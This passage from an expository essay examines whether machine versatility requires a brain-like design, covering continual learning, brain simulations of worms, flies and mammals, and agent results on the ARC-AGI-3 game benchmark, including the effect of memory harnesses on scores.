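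Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They used a small network, representing the genome, to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. They compressed several standard networks by a factor of hundreds or more, and the larger network sometimes performed almost as well before any training as a fully trained one. The tasks were much simpler than an animal's life, so the study shows only that a short recipe can produce a capable network.

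Zador and Heyes disagree mainly about how much the inborn rules specify. Heyes thinks they provide general learning mechanisms and a few biases of attention. Zador thinks they provide circuits that allow animals to learn particular things very quickly. He argues that a clever general-purpose learning method can't explain how much young animals can do. We can't settle the disagreement from the size of the genome, since six billion bits are enough to encode either kind of rules.

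### Copying an adult or a newborn

For the argument from the brain, it matters a great deal whose brain the machine matches.

If engineers copied an adult accountant's brain in enough detail to preserve the strengths of the connections between her neurons, the copy would include everything she had learned, such as reading, arithmetic and tax law. It would do so even though her culture had supplied these abilities. The view that human capability is mostly learned is therefore no objection to premise 4 when the computation is that of an adult brain.

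Two systems can have the same architecture and very different capabilities. A copy of a newborn's brain would have the same architecture as the accountant's, but it couldn't add until someone taught it. Gadgets make the boundary between architecture and knowledge hard to draw. The reading mechanism counts as knowledge by Langley and colleagues' definition because people acquire it, but once acquired, it works like part of the architecture.

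Takahashi's phrase "computationally identical" fits a copy of an adult brain, but most AI developers are closer to raising a newborn, because they choose an architecture and then train it. Zador adds that a network starts with so little inborn structure that training has to supply what humans get from both evolution and childhood. This may be one reason language models need so much text.

The need for an upbringing supports the upper-bound view only if some part of that upbringing can't be given to a machine. Machines have one advantage over children here. Heyes points out that nobody can put a reading chip into a child's brain, so each generation has to teach the next. Developers can copy a trained network as often as they like, so they would have to bring it up only once.

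Even a copy of an adult brain would have to keep learning. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including most of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept his intelligence and his older memories, and he could follow a conversation, but he forgot it within minutes. He could still learn some motor skills, but he did not remember practicing them. He needed care for the rest of his life. A brain emulation whose connections could not change would be at least as limited as he was, even if it did well on a test of general ability.

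### Why networks forget

Continual learning is learning that continues after deployment without erasing what the system learned before. It is difficult for neural networks because the same connections store many things at once.

A network with two connections can illustrate this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are inputs and the w's are the connection strengths, or weights. It first learns to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now gets the new example right, but outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would satisfy both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't lead the network to them.

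In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. They trained a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it rapidly lost the ability to add one, whereas children do not forget how to count when they learn the two-times table.

The oldest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This works well, but the developers have to keep the old data and retrain on it repeatedly. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and replaying them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Other methods protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or add new weights. Soar avoids the problem because chunking adds rules without altering the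 existing ones.

### Learning in context

Language models can also adapt without any change to their weights. A model's context window holds the text it can use at one time, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game there, a good model can play it immediately. Because the weights stay the same, the model keeps everything it learned in training, but it can no longer play the game once the rules leave the window.

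Developers can make the adaptation last longer by letting a model write notes to itself and read them later, but whether this is enough is disputed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that some skills are very hard to learn from notes, however good the notes are. He compared the approach to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written advice for the next.

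The comparison is somewhat unfair to current models, which start a task with a lot of relevant training, whereas Patel's students have never played. For many office jobs, a capable model might need only a clear record of the company's habits. Models would have the most difficulty with jobs that depend on thousands of small adjustments that nobody can put into words, as with the skilled coping that Dreyfus described.

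The boundary between the two kinds of learning is not sharp. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues built models that change some of their weights as they read, so that the weights store a compressed version of the text (*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, 2025). At a length of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), their model ran 2.7 times faster than a standard one that looks back over the whole text, and predicted the next token about as well. It was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, because compression loses details.

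### Changing the weights without losing old knowledge

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have made lasting changes with less forgetting.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, of which it uses only a few at a time. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. They then asked it unrelated questions to measure how much it had forgotten. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and 71% after LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts about equally well in each case.

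This is a large improvement, though 11% is still a substantial loss for a system that has to keep learning. If each of ten such rounds removed 11% of the remaining score, the score would fall to about 31% of its original value. The losses might not accumulate this way, and a real system could use smaller updates. The experiment also concerned facts, which are easier to keep separate than skills.

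Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model read a passage, write study material about what followed from it, and train on that material. They used reinforcement learning to reward material that led to better answers. After training on its own material, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. The method was also slow, since testing a single set of study material took 30 to 45 seconds.

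In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used what a model learns from its context to train its weights. A model often performs a new task better with a worked example in its context. The method has the model attempt the task without the example, then adjusts its weights to make its answers more like those it would give with the example. Because the model learns from its own answers, its weights need to change less than if it copied someone else's. On a set of science questions it scored about 70%, compared with 66% for ordinary training on the examples, and it kept more of its earlier abilities. A single model also learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

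The method depends on how much the model can already learn from an example in its context, so it should help least with tasks that are entirely new to the model. It also needs someone to supply good examples. A person in a new job has to keep working out, for years, which of many experiences are worth learning from, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could do the same. They do show that forgetting varies greatly with the training method, so forgetting is weak evidence that machines are inherently limited.

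## What brain simulations have shown

A copy of a brain would have the brain's abilities only if it included every detail those abilities depend on. Nobody can deduce which details those are, but neuroscientists can build models that leave some details out and check what still works. They have tried this with worms, flies and mice, and they have run networks as large as the human brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three parts: recording what the neurons of a living animal do, mapping how those neurons connect, and combining the results in a model, preferably one that controls a body. A map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them is called a connectome.

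Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace because they are larger and have more complicated shapes.

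Recording neural activity is further behind, and nobody has yet recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. The best results are about half of a worm's neurons, some 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, and a million neurons in a mouse, which is under 2% of its total. The mouse recording captured only two images a second, too few to catch individual spikes. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain.

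Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit on brain simulation than hardware. They estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single advanced AI chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip has. Very few datasets include both the brain activity and the wiring of the same animal, and those that do often lack molecular details. Recording a brain's activity may also not be enough to determine a model of it, because different connection strengths can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch neurons on or off and measure the effects.

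### The worm

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. They had spent about 15 years tracing the neurons by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does, although its range of behavior is modest. It crawls, searches for food, follows chemical and temperature gradients, learns to avoid things that have harmed it, and sleeps.

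The diagram leaves out much that a modeller needs. It shows where the synapses are but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit the next neuron. It also combines parts of several animals. Mostly the same neurons touch in different worms, but up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. These worms all crawl and feed, so either much of the exact wiring doesn't matter for such behaviour or other properties of the neurons compensate for the differences.

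Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the diagram predicts the way signals travel. They used 113 worms with genetic changes that let them activate any neuron with a pulse of light and see which others became active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while the worms were awake but unable to move. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

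Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment, taking connection strengths from the wiring diagram and estimating from gene activity which connections were inhibitory. Measured responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones, but its predictions of how strongly each neuron would respond were worse than predicting the same average response for every pair. In the experiment, many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse passed on no detectable signal. The simulation still matched the measurements poorly when the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs of the known connections to fit the data.

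Part of the reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift through the tissue and act on cells the neurons don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this release. Signals in the mutants followed the wiring diagram somewhat more closely, though still not well. Some of the drifting molecules took effect in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them as a slow background influence.

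A model of the worm therefore needs more than its wiring diagram. It is less clear how far this applies to people. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the worm depends unusually heavily on signals outside its ordinary connections, although mammals have the same molecular machinery. The result does not support the upper-bound view, because a model can include drifting molecules once somebody has measured them.

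In BAAIWorm (2024), Zhao and colleagues tried to join the worm's nervous system to a body. They modelled 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles. They checked five of the simulated neurons against electrical measurements and gave the others properties based on their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated much as it is in real worms. The typical error in these correlations was about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated worm can sense a chemical and zigzag towards it as a real worm does, and removing its synapses makes it move badly.

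The worm model is an achievement, but it covers one behaviour and fewer than half of the worm's neurons. The match in activity is weak evidence that the model works as a worm does, because the developers tuned the model's synapses to produce that match.

Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with data at the rate they observed, predicting two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

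### What the fly's wiring predicts

The brain of an adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues used its connectome to build a very simple model of the entire brain. Each simulated neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which gradually decays, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. All the simulated neurons have the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by the same constant throughout the brain, and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases.

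Shiu and colleagues fitted only the constant, choosing it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends its mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then predicted the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons involved in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. The model also led to the discovery that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e inhibits feeding.

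This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can account for some of what a brain does. But the 91% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the tested neurons had any effect. If few did, a model that always predicted "no effect" would also score well. The simulated brain is inactive until stimulated, and it lacks hunger, learning and the slower chemical signals that change how a fly responds.

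Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's visual system by combining its wiring with knowledge of what the circuit is for. The model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. They took the connections from electron microscope data, then trained the network to detect movement in scenes from an animated film. Training set the properties they had left open, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The trained model's neurons behaved like the corresponding neurons in real flies. For example, the types that respond to movement in only one direction in the fly also did so in the model. When they tested versions with incorrect wiring, or with errors in which connections excite and which inhibit, the results were much worse.

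Training a simulation on a task can sometimes make up for missing measurements. This works well for a circuit that detects motion, because researchers know what the circuit has to do, but a whole brain has no single task on which they could train a simulation of it.

These successes came from an easier test than the worm results did, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted the effects of strong pathways that other researchers had already studied, whereas Randi and colleagues compared response sizes across most of the worm's head. Predictions from the worm's wiring were also more accurate when they only had to distinguish large responses from small ones.

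### The fly that Eon Systems built

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked through a sandpit towards slices of banana, stopped to clean itself, and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more cautious. It described a combination of published parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's model of vision, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Shiu was on Eon's team and had co-written the 2025 report with Zanichelli.

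The system works in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the brain model. Virtual dust, for instance, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The program calculates how activity spreads through the simulated brain.
3. It reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts this into instructions such as a speed or a direction.
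4. Separate controllers move the body accordingly for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of the skill viewers saw came from the controllers in the last step, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The brain model only determined when the simulated fly went forward, turned or groomed. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, which turns them into leg movements. The nerve cord contains about 33,000 neurons in males. Eon used only a handful of the command neurons and did not simulate the nerve cord.

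Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the simulation's equivalent of the engine did not come from a fly's nervous system. Eon also set by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. The simulated visual activity had so little influence on behaviour that the company called it "decorative". The 15-millisecond exchange may also be too slow for some behaviours. The simulated fly could not learn, and it would respond to sugar in the same way whether or not it had just eaten.

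Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with so much built-in skill hides the brain model's mistakes. A badly timed signal still produces what looks like a step if it reaches a controller that can already walk. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at any moment. Eon trained the walking routines rather than hard-coding them, but they still did not come from the connectome.

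The criticism is largely right. A three-rule program (clean off dust, eat sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) could have produced a very similar video with the same controllers. In Eon's version, the signals did pass through a simulated brain, and the fly's wiring carried them to suitable command neurons. But Shiu's model had already shown this for feeding and grooming in 2024, without a body.

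Eon Systems itself warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels, but that usage would make Shiu's original model an upload too.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In 2026, the neuroscientist Bingni Brunton and colleagues showed that lifelike movement proves little. They built a "digital sphinx" from a worm's connectome and a fly's simulated body.

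The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its parts. Brunton and colleagues fed random combinations of the sensors' signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints, rewarding it for reproducing the leg movements of real flies. They did not change the connections between the worm's neurons.

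The sphinx walked realistically, with a fly's joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network. The worm's connectome only had to supply it with sufficiently varied activity, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

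Eon built its fly differently, linking known command neurons to particular actions instead of training a network to interpret the whole brain's output. The sphinx experiment still undermines any argument that a simulation is a faithful copy because it walks realistically. The sphinx really could walk in its simulated world without a faithful copy of any brain, but there is no reason to expect it to groom, feed or escape from a predator. A faithful copy of a fly's nervous system should do all of these.

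### Flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and at Google published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. According to Gizmodo, it has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Unlike the connectome in Eon's demonstration, it includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

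Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes how one fed images from the shooting game Doom into the simulated sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player's movements. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing neurons, which were supposed to help the network learn from its mistakes. Another programmer used the connectome to steer Mario through Super Mario 64, but Mario ran into walls.

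The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked into how such demonstrations worked. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, he reports that most of those whose source he could find did not show a complete path from sensing to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber version, in which the fly slices blocks in time to music, said that it had trained too much on one song and failed on others. It also made little use of what it saw. Other programmers placed a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or changed the strengths of its connections through training. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in those cases.

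Beat Saber is a small example of the difference between performance and task versatility. A player who could slice blocks to only one song would have memorised a sequence of movements. A different song is a mild distribution shift, but the system could not handle it.

Mineault still welcomes the public's interest and thinks some real science may come of it. He considers a complete loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem, because even the new map lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

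### Matching the size of a mammal's brain

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen to simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. They also give figures for two other recent simulations, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists earlier ones.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early network on the scale of a mouse's cortex | 8 million | 50 billion | BlueGene/L, 4,096 processors |
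| Large network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes |

The network on the K computer needed about 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity. A German team at Jülich has been preparing a network of about 20 billion neurons, roughly the scale of the human cortex, for the JUPITER supercomputer.

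The number of neurons is a poor guide to how detailed a simulation is. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku has about as many neurons as the early network but models their biophysics in far more detail. Based on the speeds that Feng and colleagues report, it performed nearly 3,000 times as many operations per neuron, per second of running time, as CerebroSim.

CerebroSim performed about 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, well above Carlsmith's central estimate of how much is enough to match human abilities. Feng and colleagues offer it as a tool for studying brain disorders and testing treatments, and do not claim it can do what a person does. There is no reason to expect it to, since nobody knows the wiring it would need.

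Its connections come from MRI scans, which show the thick bundles of fibres between regions but not individual synapses. A typical scan can distinguish points about a millimetre apart. In the one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped in full detail, they identified about 16,000 neurons but have fully checked the wiring of only 104. Modellers therefore have to fill in everything too small for the scan to show using general rules about how neurons connect.

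To save memory, CerebroSim can also regenerate synapses from a rule as it runs, much as Izhikevich's simulation did. A general rule could not generate a person's knowledge of tax law or of a friend's face, so a program that regenerates its synapses would have to store any changes from learning separately.

The Blue Brain Project, which began before large connectomes existed, had a similar problem at a smaller scale. It simulated 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex in great detail. To wire them, its researchers placed realistic neuron shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected branches that came close together, and removed connections until their density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain built this way is realistically connected only in a statistical sense. The simulation could reproduce some activity seen in living animals, but different combinations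 of settings might have done so too.

The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex is smaller, with about 230,000 neurons, but has been more useful for testing ideas about wiring. Billeh and colleagues (2020) compared the model's responses to moving patterns with recordings from mice and used the model to predict how certain neurons connect. Independent experiments confirmed some of the predictions. Researchers later found a mismatch between the model and another kind of measurement, which they reduced by adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

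In 2025, Wang and colleagues instead trained an artificial network to predict the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in mice that were watching films. The network could also predict responses to films that were not in its training data. It used no wiring diagram, so it is closer to a simulation than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Both models cover part of the visual cortex, and neither performs the tasks a mouse needs to survive, such as finding food or avoiding predators.

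### What a successful copy would have to do

Researchers have no agreed test for a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on how accurate the wiring is, how many neurons and cell types they include, whether connections can change, and several other features. No existing model scores highly on all of them. A model that did would still be only a candidate, because its accuracy would have to be tested separately. The group wants tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as the prediction of neural activity.

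The Carboncopies Foundation also wants a copy's internal activity to match the original's. A copied fly, for example, should have the ring of active neurons that a real fly uses as a compass. When judging capability, this match matters only as a reason to trust the copy in untested situations.

The most convincing behavioural test would be whether the system does something that nobody trained any part of it to do. Real flies escape when a dark shape quickly grows larger. Eon Systems reports that the neurons that detect this also activate escape neurons in its brain model, but it has not connected the escape neurons to the body. If somebody added a simulated nerve cord and muscles without training an escape controller, and the simulated fly jumped away, that would be strong evidence that copying the wiring had reproduced the ability.

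Researchers should then scramble the wiring, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the test. If the simulated fly with scrambled wiring escapes just as well, the ability comes from some other part of the system. Lappalainen and colleagues made such comparisons for motion vision and found that the correct wiring mattered, but Eon's account does not include one.

Learning would be a harder test. A male fly remembers being rejected by females and changes how he courts. A copy should do the same after a simulated rejection, without help from its programmers. Shiu's model could not, because its connections never change.

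Researchers can also test a simulation by silencing the same neurons in it and in the real animal, then seeing whether both lose the same abilities. Shiu's model has done well on tests like this for feeding and grooming. Randi and colleagues' measurements allow a similar check for worms. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers stimulated the neurons of a simulated circuit one at a time to compare the responses with those of living worms.

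With tests like these, researchers could find the necessary level of detail by removing the drifting molecules, the differences between cell types or the changes in synapses from a successful model and seeing which abilities disappear. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, for which complete data are within reach.

A brain copy made from synapse counts and average strengths might be good enough for a fly but not for an adult person, whose learned abilities depend on the strengths of particular synapses. Fly brains are very similar to one another, and Mineault points out that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning determines more of what the mammalian cortex does.

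## How versatile present AI systems are

Most AI developers train a large neural network on text, images and records of people's actions, then write software that gives it memory and tools. They aren't trying to copy a brain. If a system like this could handle as many kinds of situation as a person can, versatility would not require a brain-like design, and the upper-bound view would be false regardless of what neuroscientists learn about flies.

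The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known statement of this engineering view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that could use increasing computation had eventually beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of the problem. Many developers took this as support for training ever larger language models, but in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that these models learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

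Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model receives from all its training text. He estimates that the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying about two megabytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Much of this visual data shows how objects move and what happens when someone touches them. LeCun wants machines to learn such things from video and to plan with the resulting world model.

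He has also argued that a language model's errors compound. If each token has a small chance of taking an answer off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong, just as a machine that handles many situations in a row will eventually fail at one. Errors need not compound this way, however, if the system can notice and correct its mistakes.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training examples and badly to cases that don't. He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

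LeCun and Marcus both expect machines with a different design to do what they think language models can't. So neither holds the upper-bound view, and even if they are right, their arguments count only against the design of language models.

### An agent as a cognitive architecture

A language model on its own only continues a text. An agent is a program that runs such a model repeatedly and acts on the model's output. For example, someone might ask an agent to find out why a spreadsheet of household expenses doesn't add up.

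1. The program sends the model the request, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model writes some private reasoning, followed by either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening the file.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The program returns to step 1, until the model gives its answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

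These parts correspond to those of Soar. The record in the context window is the agent's short-term memory. Files that the agent writes and later reads are one kind of long-term memory, and the model's weights are another. The loop corresponds to Soar's decision cycle.

The weights fit Langley and colleagues' definition awkwardly. They contain what the model has learned, so they count as knowledge, but they also largely determine the next step, and in an ordinary agent they stay the same after release. Soar's designers wrote its procedure for choosing steps by hand, whereas a language agent's procedure comes from training, and the hand-written part may be a few hundred lines of code.

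This design has little in common with a brain beyond the use of a neural network. The agent has no spiking neurons or hormones, and nothing happens in it between runs of the model.

Thórisson and Helgasson's four tests give mixed results for such an agent:

- **Real-time operation.** While the model is producing its next step, the agent usually does nothing else, so on a riverbank with rising water it could have the same trouble as Soar. Developers can add deadlines and interruptions, but the basic loop has neither.
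- **Resource management.** The context window is limited, so something has to decide what stays in it. In some agents the model chooses what to write down. In others, the software summarises the older part of the record. People often decide how much computation goes into each step, by choosing a level of "reasoning effort" in advance. The agent therefore passes in part.
- **Learning.** An agent can learn the rules of a new task from its record and use them at once. It passes this test within a task, though continual learning over months is much harder.
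- **Meta-learning.** An agent can write itself advice on how to approach a type of problem, or a program that solves it. It can't change how its record affects its next step, because that depends on the weights. As Wang pointed out about older architectures, the verdict depends on which of these changes one counts.

Today's agents do somewhat better on a list of features than Soar did in 2012, but such a list doesn't show how well they work in unfamiliar situations.

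### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to measure this. Its earlier tests were static puzzles in which a system saw a few pairs of coloured grids, had to work out the rule that turned one into the other, and applied it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019. It consists of turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, so what a player learns on one level can help with the next.

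The games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark require only what *ARC Prize 2025*, following Spelke, calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games are meant to test whether a system can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without earlier exposure to the task or preparation for it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no training solved all 135 environments.

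The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, it scores

min(1, h/a)².

A system that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 therefore gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio gives a low score to a system that tries everything until something works. Later levels count for more. A full score is much better than a typical person's. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

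The best AI score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.37%. After ARC Prize rescored the results in April, the best score was 0.50%, from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from earlier trials of the format that even systems that did well on static puzzles lacked an ability central to human intelligence, learning on their own. That was a reasonable reading of the results at the time.

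ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some typical failures. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one control turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts to paint the required picture. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guessed that the game might be the arcade game Breakout and used its moves on rules that didn't apply. The models detected local effects but either didn't build a working model of the game or applied the wrong one from their training. Marcus had long predicted the second kind of failure.

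These failures became much less common within months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing memory.

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

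Astra kept notes in a compact notation it made up as it went along. One line was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, others to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that the agent was using a world model, which Richens and colleagues' theorem cannot establish from behaviour alone. It also shows an agent correcting its errors, a possibility LeCun omits from his argument.

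ARC Prize counts only actions in the game, so a system loses no points for thinking longer. Running Astra at its highest effort on the hidden games cost $17,332 with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The score also doesn't account for training, although Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge and experience into account, and Astra had read far more than any of the human players. The result shows that Astra learns a new game from very little experience *of that game*, which is what matters most for a machine already in use.

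### What memory adds

Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same games, so the difference must come from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

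Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI had found out in July how much this matters. Their *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's hidden games. The official software at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also discarded the oldest part. The agent had to keep working out its situation again, somewhat like Henry Molaison.

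Bigio and Sanders kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Together, these two changes raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

Chollet accepted in response that some help of this kind is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he would exclude software designed for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but not general settings that every customer can use. A test with Duke University illustrates why he draws the line there. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software hand-made for it, but the same approach scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The engineers had supplied the versatility, as they do for a welding robot, and it did not extend beyond the game they had studied.

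OpenAI's memory settings contain nothing about any game, so it is reasonable to count them as part of the agent, as we count the hippocampus as part of a person. They had a surprisingly large effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and OpenAI's memory features on, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

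The gap still existed in December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives newer scores for the Standard harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's highest score.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
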